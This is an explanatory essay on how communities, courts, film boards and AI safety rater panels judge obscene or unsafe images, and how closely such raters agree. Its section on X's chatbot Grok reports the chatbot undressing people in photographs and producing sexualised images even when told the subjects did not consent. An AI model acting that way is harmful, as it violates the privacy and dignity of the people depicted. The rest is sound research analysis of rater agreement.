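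The respondents were students answering for course credit. Just over 56% said the questions made them uncomfortable, and almost 40% said they were somewhat or very likely to be less than truthful when a question made them uncomfortable. Fix checked whether this changed his main findings and reports that it did not. He also argues that a broader sample would probably agree even less, because students are more alike than the residents of a city. But a broader sample might agree more, because older people tend to be stricter about pornography, as Fix notes, and adding strict people to an evenly divided group would create a majority.

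### Guessing what the neighbours think

A divided community is more of a problem if jurors can't accurately report the balance of opinion, and the Tennessee viewers apparently couldn't. After watching the violent clips, 58% personally accepted adults' access to them, but 87% thought their community tolerated it. For the depictions themselves, the figures were 50% and 83%. The much larger telephone survey found a similar gap, 53% against 74%, so the small number of viewers does not explain it. Linz and colleagues suspected that people saw slasher films in every rental shop and assumed their neighbours didn't mind them.

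The gap is harder to interpret because people said what was "acceptable" to them but what their community "tolerated", and many people tolerate things they would not call acceptable. The researchers warned that the two answers could not be compared directly for this reason. But there was no such gap for the sexual films, where the questions used the same two words: 77% of people accepted the films and 73% thought their community tolerated them. The difference in wording therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

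An earlier study by Linz and other colleagues in Charlotte, North Carolina, found the opposite error. Residents personally accepted sexually explicit films but thought other people were less tolerant. The researchers attributed this to two years of well-publicised arrests and an obscenity trial, which may have led residents to infer that most of their neighbours disapproved. If so, jurors learn the community's standard partly from prosecutors, who are supposed to follow it. The explanation is plausible, but prosecutors had also charged the Memphis films, and viewers there did not underestimate their neighbours' tolerance in the same way.

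Jurors may also assume that other people think as they do. In Fix's survey, students' ratings for themselves correlated at 0.75 with their ratings for adults generally, and at 0.56 with their ratings for education. Students who were strict about their own viewing tended to be strict about other people's, even though on average they allowed others more than they allowed themselves. Fix takes this as a reason to doubt that jurors can set their own views aside. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because he asked what students thought appropriate *for* other adults, not what other adults think. Someone who gives strict answers to both questions may still know that the neighbours disagree.

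Other surveys measured what people thought their neighbours tolerated, with conflicting results. In Cincinnati, Columbus and Indianapolis, people's own standards were the best predictor of what they thought their community tolerated. An Atlanta survey of 750 people found little consistency between the two. People may therefore commonly, but not universally, project their own standards onto their community, and neither result is evidence that they guess correctly.

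A simple model shows why this matters for a panel that has to speak for everyone. Suppose that each person's estimate mixes their own view with the community's reputation:

estimate = w × own view + (1 − w) × reputation

Here w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that people give to their own view. Adding more people from the same group corrects neither of the likely errors. The first term still includes any lean the group shares (b in the earlier formula), and the second still includes any mistake the whole town makes about itself, as people in Charlotte and Memphis may have done. If people are told to label images as "most people" would, their labels may therefore change without getting closer to what most people think.

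Giving jurors the survey results does not always solve the problem. Defence lawyers in Hawaii presented their results in more than a dozen cases, and three juries convicted anyway. Appeal courts reversed those convictions.

### A scale and a line

In *Research Design to Estimate Offensiveness of Pornographic Material in a Community*, Proctor (1990) reviewed the Charlotte surveys and found that they described local opinion but did not measure a standard. He proposed a design that separates how offensive a picture is compared with others from how much offensiveness a person will tolerate, since a yes-or-no question combines these two judgements.

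A test panel would first rank about 50 depictions, starting with Marilyn Monroe in a blowing dress and ending with the most extreme material. Researchers would keep about ten that people ranked consistently as the marks on a scale. Focus groups would then place the films on trial on that scale, and the researchers would check how well the members agreed. Finally, interviewers would show the ten items to a random sample of residents, roughly from mildest to worst, to find the point where each person stopped tolerating them.

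People might mostly agree on the order of the pictures and still disagree about where to stop. The Tennessee averages fit this idea, since they rose steadily from consenting adults to rape to child actors. Fix's results fit it less well, because the gap between men and women in his survey varied in size and even direction from item to item. Proctor expected the stopping point to depend on what people imagined. He thought it might be high if they saw themselves as helping with research and low if they pictured their teenage daughter watching.

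Proctor presented no results, and under his design someone would still have to choose the community's limit. He suggested the level of offensiveness that only a quarter of residents would accept, but conceded that one could argue for the median or the 90th percentile, and wanted both sides to agree on this before anyone collected data. The choice could decide a case, because half the Tennessee viewers accepted the violence in the slasher clips. The clips would have passed comfortably under Proctor's rule but would have been exactly at the limit under a median rule.

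## Does the legal line differ between countries and over time?

Within about a decade, courts in several countries reached conflicting verdicts on the same novel, D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of its translator and publisher in 1957. A London jury acquitted Penguin Books in 1960, and a majority of Canada's Supreme Court held in 1962 that the book was not obscene. India's Supreme Court condemned it a few years later, a ruling the court recalled in *Aveek Sarkar v. State of West Bengal* (2014). Tastes may have differed between these countries, but their courts also applied different tests.

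### What courts have to decide

| Where | What makes sexual material obscene today |
|---|---|
| England and Wales | As a whole, it tends to deprave and corrupt the people likely to see it |
| Canada | It causes harm, or a significant risk of harm, serious enough to be incompatible with a functioning society |
| India | The average person, applying current national standards, would find that it excites lustful thoughts |
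| Japan | It stirs sexual desire needlessly, offends an ordinary person's sense of shame and violates sexual morality |

The English test is in the *Obscene Publications Act 1959*. Parliament kept the "deprave and corrupt" wording of *Hicklin*, but tied it to the people likely to come across the material in the circumstances. At the Penguin trial, the judge told jurors to consider people who could buy the novel cheaply or borrow it from a library, as well as students reading it under guidance. He also said that being shocked and disgusted was not enough to decide the case. Conversely, *Obscene communication and publication offences* (Ormerod and Laird, 2021) explains that an article can be obscene without being filthy, lewd or disgusting. Jurors therefore have to predict an effect on other people's morals that is hard to observe. Index on Censorship's *Free Speech and the Law Obscene Publications*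 (2020) calls the definition "notoriously vague".

Since 2008, English law has also made it a crime to possess realistic pornographic images of specific acts, including life-threatening violence and sex with animals or corpses. Parliament later added rape. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Obscene Publications* guidance, prosecutors should use this law for possession, while distribution may still fall under the 1959 Act. Two raters could probably agree on whether a picture shows an animal, but jurors must also decide whether the image is "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character", which is a judgement of taste.

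Canada tried to remove taste from its legal test. In *R. v. Butler* (1992), its Supreme Court judged obscenity by what the community would tolerate, and held that Canadians generally tolerated explicit sex that was neither violent nor degrading, unless its makers had used children. In *R. v. Labaye* (2005), the court held by seven votes to two that group sex among consenting adults in a Montreal club was not indecent, and replaced community tolerance with a test of harm for both indecency and obscenity. The judges wanted a norm of "objectively ascertainable harm instead of subjective disapproval", as quoted in *Reconstitutions of Harm*, a study of the later cases.

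The change may have been smaller than it sounds. *Reconstitutions of Harm* concludes that judges still fill gaps in the evidence with circumstantial evidence and intangible harms, guided by their own tastes. Jochelson and Kramar, in *Governing through Precaution to Protect Equality and Freedom*, go further and argue that a test based on the risk of harm removes the need for empirical evidence of harm. If they are right, a safety team that replaces "offensive" with "harmful" in its instructions will not get more consistent labels unless it also specifies which harm it means and what would count as evidence of it.

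India moved in the opposite direction, towards community standards. *Aveek Sarkar* concerned a photograph of the tennis player Boris Becker posing nude with his fiancée, Barbara Feltus, with his arm covering her breasts. Her father had taken it, and the German magazine *Stern* had published it with an interview in which the couple spoke out against racism. When an Indian sports magazine and a Kolkata newspaper reprinted the picture in 1993, a lawyer complained that it would corrupt the young. A magistrate let the case proceed, and the Calcutta High Court refused to stop it.

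The Supreme Court of India ended the prosecution in 2014. It rejected *Hicklin* and said judges should apply national standards rather than those of "a group of susceptible or sensitive persons". The judges relied heavily on the picture's message, which they took to be that love matters more than skin colour. They also cited an earlier ruling on *Bandit Queen*, a film in which men strip a woman and parade her naked through a village. The judges in that case had compared the scene to the naked prisoners in *Schindler's List* and held that the scene was meant to arouse pity and disgust. A rater who saw the picture without its article, or a still of the scene without the film, would lack the context the courts treated as decisive.

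The Indian judges noted that the case came from the 1990s but that "we are in 2014", and said they had to consider contemporary mores. They seem to have meant the mores of 2014. The American judge in Gerald Belfer's case had instead looked to the time of the charge. Anyone who reuses old labels faces the same choice between the standards of the year people made them and those of the year the model is used.

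In Japan, Article 175 of the Penal Code makes it a crime to distribute or publicly display obscene material but does not define "obscene", and the test in the table comes from the courts. Pornography is legal and widely sold there, but producers blur the genitals to stay within the law. Distributing an unblurred film that an American jury might not find obscene can therefore be a crime in Japan, even though the blurred version is sold openly.

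Japan's Supreme Court upheld a customs ban on a catalogue of Robert Mapplethorpe's work in 1999, but in 2008 it found that a book containing some of the same photographs was not indecent. Changing morals may explain the different rulings, but so may the context, because the explicit photographs in the 2008 case took up only a small part of a long art book.

The European Court of Human Rights has mostly declined to set one legal line for its member states. *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) concerned *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for schoolchildren with a section on sex. English courts had convicted its publisher, although the book circulated freely in most of the other member states. The Court found that member states shared no uniform conception of morals and held that national authorities were better placed to judge what their own countries needed.

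The judges reasoned in much the same way in *Müller and Others v. Switzerland* (1988), where Swiss courts had fined a painter and the organisers of an exhibition in Fribourg over three sexually explicit paintings. The painter had shown similar work elsewhere in Switzerland without being prosecuted. In both cases the judges assumed that Europeans disagree but did not measure how much, so the rulings are better evidence of how much variation the law permits than of how much exists.

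### One film, many boards

Film classification allows a more direct comparison, because national boards rate many of the same films. However, they mainly decide what is suitable for children of different ages rather than what adults may see.

Leenders and Eliashberg (2011), in *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings*, collected ratings from nine countries between 1996 and 2000, mostly for Hollywood films. They converted each rating into the youngest age at which someone could watch without a parent. The average was 14.1 years in the United States, 12.8 in Britain, 10.6 in Sweden and 1.6 in France. France's lowest age limit is 12, so at most about one in eight films in the French sample had any limit. The samples differed, with 227 films for the United States and 93 for France, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

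The boards also differed over which films to restrict more. Australia set the age at 10 for *Godzilla* and 15 for the romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding*. Sweden set it at 11 for *Godzilla* and let children of any age see the comedy, while the United States chose 13 for both. The Australian and Swedish ratings therefore differ in more than overall strictness.

Leenders and Eliashberg also found that boards with experts in fields such as psychology were more lenient than boards of parents or other laypeople, and that larger boards were stricter. These findings would matter a great deal for small panels, but the evidence is thin. Only the French and Italian boards included experts, and those two countries were also the most lenient, so anything else they had in common could have produced the same result. They also used six characteristics of boards and national cultures to explain differences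 among just nine countries.

The film researcher Stephen Follows made a larger comparison in *Which countries care most about sex in movies?* He collected ratings from 44 countries for 5,918 films released between 2000 and 2023, and calculated how closely each country's ratings correlated with the amount of sex in a film. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose in perfect step, and 0 would mean no relationship. He did the same for violence in *Which countries care most about violence in movies*.

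| Country | Correlation with sexual content | Correlation with violence |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Canada | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| United Kingdom | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Norway | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Denmark | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Sweden | 0.16 | 0.71 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that goes with a type of content. That share is about half for violence and under 3% for sex in Sweden, but 14% for violence and 31% for sex in Singapore. For swearing, Follows's *Which countries are most offended by swearing in films?* reported correlations of 0.67 in the United States and South Africa, 0.37 in France and 0.32 in Italy.

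These figures show which kinds of content a country's ratings track, but they don't directly measure how strict the country is. A board could restrict very few films and still have a high correlation with violence if those films were the most violent ones. Films with a lot of sex may also have a lot of swearing, and simple correlations cannot separate the two. Follows measured the content of the British and American versions, but distributors cut some films for other markets.

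Price, Palsson and Gentile (2014) found a similar pattern when they studied which of more than 1,000 films received a mature rating. Scandinavian countries gave the least weight to sex and the most to violence. Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave the most weight to profanity and the least to violence. The two analyses agree less on American attitudes to sex. Price and colleagues found that the United States, along with Asian countries, gave sex the most weight, whereas Follows's American correlation of 0.44 is the same as Britain's and below Canada's. The two measures differ, since Price and colleagues looked only at mature ratings and Follows used the whole scale.

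The Nordic result is probably the most important one for an image model, because the tag "unsafe" covers both sex and violence. A panel that rated like Sweden's board would train a model strongly against gore and hardly at all against nudity, while a panel that rated like Singapore's would do something closer to the reverse, even if each panel were perfectly consistent.

Boards also change their standards over time. According to the Harvard Gazette (2004), the public health researchers Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota found that violence, sex and profanity in American films increased significantly between 1992 and 2003. Violence rose within the PG and PG-13 ratings, and sexual content rose within PG, PG-13 and R. They took this as a sign that the American board had become more lenient. *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, which covers top-grossing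 films from 1950 to 2006, also found that ratings had loosened for violence, but not for sex. The American standard for violence has therefore very likely loosened, while the evidence on sex is mixed.

### Where laws converge

Countries agree most about sexual images of real children. Nearly all ban them, including countries that disagree about adult pornography, and international treaties require many to do so. Countries agree less when no real child is involved. England bans possession of some pornographic drawings of children, whereas Japan's 2014 ban on possessing child pornography excluded manga and animation.

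More recently, legislators have begun to agree on restricting sexual images of adults who did not consent to them. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish someone's intimate images without consent, subject to some conditions about privacy, harm and public concern. It covers realistic AI fakes as well as photographs. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

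Before 2025, England already punished the sharing of real or fake intimate images without consent. That year, Parliament also made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody ever shares it. The offence took effect in early 2026. That September, Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

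The United States and England define illegal intimate images differently. The American Act covers only nudity and sexual acts, while the English definition of an intimate image also includes people covered only by underwear. An AI edit that puts a clothed woman in her underwear can therefore be illegal in England but fall outside the American Act. Swimwear is less clear. Consent matters under both laws, but legislators still have to define "intimate", and they disagree about that much as they do about obscenity.

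### Grok and the missing consent

That difference mattered in late 2025, when users of the social network X began asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok over the New Year period. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images in the study showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people presenting as women. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) describes protests from governments around the world.

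Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X over Grok's sexual deepfakes on 12 January 2026. Within days, X said that Grok would stop "undressing" real people where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Under that policy, whether Grok may make an edit depends on local law, even though the country makes no difference to whether the person in the photograph consented.

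Whether the law applied also depended on the form of the service. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explained that Ofcom could investigate X but not the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act did not cover that kind of generation. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* noted that the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, opened another investigation.

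Ofcom's investigation of X is still open, with no finding yet. In October 2026, Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, after X had fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts reach pornography (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Raters can't tell from an image alone whether the people in it consented to its publication. A couple's private photograph looks the same whether both partners agreed to publish it or one of them posted it in revenge. Suppose that raters see 100 similar pictures of women in underwear, and that 30 of the women did not consent. Since the raters can't tell which 30, it makes sense to give all 100 pictures the same label. If they choose "safe", they miss all 30 violations, and if they choose "unsafe", they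 reject 70 acceptable pictures. Raters can therefore agree on every picture and still mislabel many of them.

Information about consent may be in the request even when it is not visible in the image. Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced new restrictions, and that it sometimes made sexualised images even when they told it the subjects did not consent. In some cases, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, the reporters had said that the people in the photographs were abuse victims. A rater who saw only the finished picture would have missed the lack of consent, but the request would have made the decision easy.

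The problem does not arise for every generated image. The prompts in the D3PO experiment named nobody, and an invented person cannot give or refuse consent, so raters who saw only the picture would miss little about consent. They would miss much more if the model edited uploaded photographs or could produce a recognisable likeness of a real person. Raters for such a model would need to see the request and the original photograph, and would usually still have to rely on the user's word about consent.

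## How closely do raters agree about unsafe images?

Several research teams have asked people to label generated images and published how closely the raters agreed. Agreement scores, corrected for chance, range from about 0.24 to nearly 0.8. Much of that spread comes from which images each team chose and whom it asked to judge them. These studies are more direct evidence of how people judge pictures than the decisions of film boards and courts, which apply national rules.

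### A thousand disputed pictures

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) report one of the lowest scores, an overall reliability of 0.24. It comes from DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), a dataset they built to capture disagreement. DIVE contains 1,000 pairs, each a written prompt and the picture that a text-to-image model produced from it. Of these pairs, 300 are sexually explicit, 250 are violent and 450 involve bias, meaning hate or stereotypes. The 637 raters came in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups defined by gender (men or women), age (18–27, 28–43, or 44 and over) and ethnicity (Black, East Asian, Latinx, South Asian or White). Each person rated about 50 pairs, and each pair received an average of 32 ratings from people in 20 to 30 of the groups.

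That score describes hard cases, because Rastogi and colleagues chose pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, an open challenge whose participants looked for innocent-seeming prompts that produce unsafe pictures. Five policy raters, trained to apply a written safety policy, had already judged each submission. Rastogi and colleagues first took the pairs on which these five raters and the submitter were most evenly split, and used less disputed pairs only when those ran out.

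| Policy raters who said "unsafe" | All submitted pairs | Pairs in DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,768 | 366 |
| 1 of 5 | 447 | 228 |
| 2 of 5 | 219 | 165 |
| 3 of 5 | 196 | 134 |
| 4 of 5 | 281 | 52 |
| All 5 | 2,308 | 55 |

Either all or none of the policy raters said "unsafe" in 78% of submissions, but in only 42% of the pairs selected for DIVE. In 366 of the DIVE pairs, only the person who submitted the picture had called it unsafe.

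If we treat "unsure" as not unsafe, these counts give the policy raters a kappa of about 0.79 for all submissions and 0.29 for the DIVE pairs. The training and the policy were the same in both cases, so the choice of pictures alone lowered agreement from strong to weak. The drop is somewhat exaggerated, because some of the disagreements were probably slips that the raters would not repeat on a second look. But 0.29 is close to the 0.24 for DIVE's untrained raters, which suggests that DIVE's low score is due more to the difficulty of the pictures than to the variety of the raters.

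Rastogi and colleagues also accepted only raters who lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education, and had agreed in advance to see harmful content. Like the Tennessee film study, theirs therefore left out people who refuse to look at such pictures. Those people would probably have given higher harm scores.

### Small differences between groups

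Raters saw the prompt first and had to click to reveal the picture. They then scored how harmful or offensive they found it themselves, and how harmful or offensive other people would find it, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely). These were the average scores for some of the groups:

| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
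| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 |

Rastogi and colleagues compared scores for pictures on the same topic while holding the raters' other characteristics constant. They estimated the probability that a rater from one group would give a higher score than a rater from another, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no difference. For harm to oneself, the probability was 0.55 that a woman would score higher than a man and 0.57 that a Black rater would score higher than a White rater. Between the youngest and oldest raters, it was 0.503, which is statistically significant with nearly 32,000 ratings but makes no practical difference.

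Raters of the same gender, age group or ethnicity didn't agree much better than raters in general, so these groups don't explain most of the disagreement. Reliability was 0.24 among men and 0.25 among women, and it stayed between 0.23 and 0.27 within every age group and every ethnicity. A few narrower groups agreed more. For example, reliability was 0.33 among Black raters aged 18 to 27, compared with 0.24 between them and everyone else. Among East Asian raters aged 44 and over it was only 0.19, and they agreed slightly better with raters outside their group.

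Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals, and a panel with one member from each group would still show most of it. Some raters may hold settled views that differ for reasons other than age, gender and ethnicity. In Fix's survey of Atlanta students, for example, students who were more religious gave stricter ratings. Other raters may have been careless or unsure. Researchers could distinguish settled views from carelessness or uncertainty only by asking the same people again.

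The groups' scores were closer for harm to others. A woman's score exceeded a man's with probability 0.52, and a Black rater's exceeded a White rater's with probability 0.53. Perhaps people who react differently still agree on what offends the public, as American courts assume jurors do. But the raters seem to have overestimated how much offence other people take. On average, they scored harm to themselves at just under 1.0 and harm to others at about 1.3. Residents of Charlotte made the same kind of mistake about their neighbours.

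The question's wording may explain part of the disagreement. Raters had to judge how harmful "any other people" would find the image, which invites them to imagine the most easily offended viewer. Some of their comments fit this explanation. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same ratings, quotes a woman who thought that a picture of Argentinians living in poverty might offend Argentinians. Another rater could easily think most people would find the picture harmless and give it a 0, without disagreeing with her about what it shows.

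### What a panel of five would decide

Safety teams often collect three to five ratings per image and average them. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this to test whether the panel's make-up would change the outcome. For each pair, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked which averages were high enough to count as unsafe. They did this 100 times and listed the pairs that the group flagged and the others passed in at least half of the draws.

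In each category of harm, panels of women flagged between 9 and 14 pairs that panels of men passed. Of the 450 bias pairs, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other raters passed. White panels passed 17 bias pairs that everyone else flagged. Age made no large difference for explicit or violent pictures, but the youngest raters flagged more bias than the older ones.

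The rule of at least half the draws removes most of the luck in choosing a panel. If two panels have the same chance p of flagging a pair, the first flags it and the second passes it with probability p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter and so below the required half. But the rule doesn't remove luck in who was recruited. Each pair had only about six raters from any one ethnicity, so drawing five of them produced nearly the same panel every time, and one or two strict raters could put a pair on the list. The results for men and women are more reliable because each pair had about 16 raters of each.

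The simulation also leaves out the pairs that a small panel would decide by chance. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in test design, predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single rating:

reliability of n ratings = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rating. If r is 0.24, the average of two ratings has a reliability of 0.39, the average of five has 0.61, and it takes about 30 ratings to reach 0.90. The formula uses the correlation between two raters, which 0.24 only approximates. Still, two panels of five from the same pool would probably disagree about many of the DIVE pictures, even if the panels were matched on gender and ethnicity.

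### Policy raters and classifiers

Many developers rely on trained staff or software instead of a varied pool of raters. Rastogi and colleagues compared the policy raters' majority vote with the labels from two automatic image classifiers, LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma. The policy raters called 24% of the pairs unsafe, LlavaGuard 34% and ShieldGemma 25%. These rates are fairly close, but the raters and classifiers often flagged different images.

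| Type of harm | Pairs | All three said unsafe | All three said safe | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 300 | 51 | 115 | 134 (45%) |
| Violent | 250 | 21 | 87 | 142 (57%) |
| Bias | 450 | 16 | 307 | 127 (28%) |

The explicit pairs are the most relevant to the D3PO experiment. Their prompts include "woman in maid outfit" and "lesbians at the club", which hint at sex much as D3PO's "sexy pose" and "provocative art" do. Yang and colleagues' model therefore probably produced some pictures like the 134 that split the evaluators, though as a smaller share of the total, since DIVE over-represents disputed pictures. One person's tag would have decided the label for each of these pictures, unless the second person objected.

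Bias appears to be the least disputed category in the table only because the policy raters and the classifiers passed most of the bias images, many of which the larger pool objected to. Measured against the pool's most common score, the policy raters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma all missed a high proportion of the harmful bias pairs. The policy raters and LlavaGuard missed fewer of the explicit and violent pairs, while ShieldGemma did better only on the explicit ones.

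In their 2024 analysis, Rastogi and colleagues likewise found less disagreement about sexual and violent images than about biased ones. They measured disagreement as the share of the pool's flagged images that the policy raters had passed. This measure omits images that the policy raters flagged and the pool passed, which account for many of the disagreements about violence. The evidence of closer agreement is therefore stronger for sexual images than for violent ones.

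The policy raters applied a rulebook and the pool gave personal reactions, so neither group's labels can be treated as the correct ones. Rastogi and colleagues didn't know the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from training and how much from background.

They also tested whether a language model could stand in for each group. They gave a small version of Google's Gemma the picture and the instructions, and asked for a score from 0 to 4. With a plain prompt, its scores had almost no correlation with people's (0.02). When the prompt described the group whose view it should take, the correlation rose to 0.23. Part of the gain may have come from explaining the scale, because the prompt that described a group also defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, and the plain prompt did not.

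### Why other teams report higher scores

Small teams of trained annotators usually report much better agreement. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) generated images from prompts meant to produce unsafe content. Two annotators labeled a random 400 of them as safe or unsafe, with a kappa of 0.79. In Zhang and colleagues' work on the DiSCO method, three annotators reached a kappa of 0.74 on 510 images.

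Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, had three annotators judge AI models' responses to malicious requests. Average pairwise kappa was 0.85 when the annotators also considered the request and 0.74 when they judged the output alone. Only 619 of the 2,939 outputs were images, and the rest were text. For edited images judged alone, kappa fell to 0.63. Peng and colleagues explain that a request such as "make this person look injured" may change a picture only slightly, so the harm is hard to see without the request. Raters judging consent also need information from outside the picture.

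**Item selection** raises these scores, just as it lowered DIVE's. Zhang and colleagues calculated kappa after removing the 52 of 562 images that at least one annotator had marked "uncertain". All three annotators agreed on 81% of the remaining images, or 73% of the full set if the removed images count as lacking agreement. Peng and colleagues excluded biased images because they considered them too subjective to label, and bias is where DIVE's raters differed most from the policy raters. Leng and colleagues made no such exclusions, so their 0.79 is better evidence that trained people can agree about a fairly ordinary batch of provocative images.

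Training and screening also raise agreement, partly by excluding people who would have disagreed. *VModA* (2025), which describes a system for moderating unsafe images, required annotators to score at least 80% on a test before starting work. The test used only images on which the system's output matched the original label, so most were probably clear cases. At least two annotators then had to agree on each final label. Written guidelines may change people's judgements as well as screen people out, and experiments on instructions can test this more directly.

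The annotators in these studies also resemble one another. Leng and colleagues' two annotators both had at least a master's degree in computer science or a related field and had evaluated unsafe images before, and all of Peng and colleagues' annotators had backgrounds in AI safety. Their agreement is good evidence that a similar specialist would give similar labels, but weak evidence about anyone else. A shared background also does not guarantee high agreement. The annotators for *RISE* (2026) all came from its author team, but with minimal guidance and many borderline images, they reached kappas of only 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hate.

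Base rates make the scores harder to compare. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images with human-like characters, two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the labels, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.56. Together, these figures imply that the annotators labeled about one image in 20 as hateful. When they disagreed, a third annotator chose "hateful" 66% of the time. If the third annotator was usually right, a person working alone would miss hateful images more often than flag harmless ones.

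*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a safety benchmark for Korea, reports agreement of 0.91 on a sample of 100 generated items. This figure is Gwet's AC1, which can be high where kappa is low, so it is not comparable with the kappas above.

A balanced sample removes this problem but doesn't guarantee a high score. For *Whose Values?* (2025), two of the researchers labeled 200 social media posts, half of which a classifier had tagged as "not safe for work". They had a codebook and considered the task comparatively easy, but their kappa was 0.65.

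*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how closely raters agree about sexual content when nobody has picked out the hard cases. Three native speakers labelled tweets for each of eight languages, and three annotators did so for each of four English-speaking countries. They judged only the text of the tweets, not any pictures. For adult content, which included strongly suggestive material, average kappa was 0.71 across the languages and 0.53 across the countries, although raw agreement was above 97%. When the annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, kappa was 0.50 overall.

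Agreement scores for adult content ranged from 0.34 in the Nigerian sample to 0.92 in the Turkish one. Each team had only three people, so one unusual annotator could cause much of that variation. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Nigerians disagree more than Turks, and better evidence that small teams can get very different scores even when they use the same codebook. The 0.79 from Leng and colleagues has the same weakness because it comes from a single pair of annotators.

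The rating scale affects how much disagreement a study can detect. Most of the benchmarks asked for a choice between safe and unsafe, while DIVE had five levels. Two people who both find a picture mildly offensive may give it a 1 and a 2, a difference that a safe/unsafe label could hide. Rastogi and colleagues noticed that some groups used the ends of the scale more and others the middle, so people may score a picture differently even if they mostly agree on how bad it is.

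In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators judged whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse requests and answers in a dataset that combines images and text. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 decisions, but most of that agreement was on items that both would allow. When at least one annotator chose another action, they agreed only 68% of the time.

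## Do judgements differ between cultures and communities?

In DIVE, judgements differed only slightly by gender, age and ethnicity, but all the raters lived in the United States or Britain. Judgements may differ more between people in Jakarta and Stockholm. If they do, raters recruited in one place will share a bias that adding more raters from the same place cannot remove. If most disagreement is instead between individuals in the same place, the number of raters matters more than where they live.

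### Individuals differ more than countries

The largest direct test used written comments rather than pictures. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". About half of the comments were likely to divide opinion.

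With the lowest point on the scale counted as 0, the average rating was 1.19 in Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but only 0.80 in Oceania and in the region that included China. The largest gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, small compared with the spread of ratings within each region. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between regions for 0.7%. Some of the variance between individuals may only reflect how people use the scale.

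These figures give a rough idea of when a local panel's lean starts to matter. Suppose that a team hires n raters from one country and wants their average strictness to match the average across all the countries. As a percentage of the total variance, the expected squared error is

error = 2.9 + 0.7 + 39.5 / n

With two raters, 85% of the error comes from which two people the team hired. With 11 raters, the country and the choice of individuals contribute equally to the error. Beyond 11, hiring more people from the same country helps less and less. For a panel as small as the one in the D3PO experiment, differences between individuals are therefore probably a bigger problem than nationality, at least for overall strictness.

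*Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* analysed 18,125 toxicity ratings by online workers in 50 countries and found that interpretations of online hate differed between countries, but differed more between individuals.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same ratings, compared agreement within regions with agreement between them. Reliability was 0.09 to 0.14 within a region and 0.09 to 0.11 between a region and the rest of the world. All these scores are low, partly because so many of the comments were disputed, but people agreed only slightly more with raters from their own region than with raters from elsewhere.

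Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, a gender or a sexual orientation. For example, most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found a complaint about transgender athletes offensive, while most raters in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and two Asian regions did not. This split does not match the usual divide between liberal and conservative countries, perhaps because people can take offence either at the complaint or at its subject.

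### Nudity and pornography

For sexual content, the best international figures come from a survey of moral attitudes. Pew Research Center's *In 25-country survey, Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens* (2026) reports that the share of adults who call viewing pornography morally unacceptable ranges from 20% in Japan to 85% in Indonesia and Nigeria. It is 36% in Sweden and 52% in the United States. Pew did not ask this question in India.

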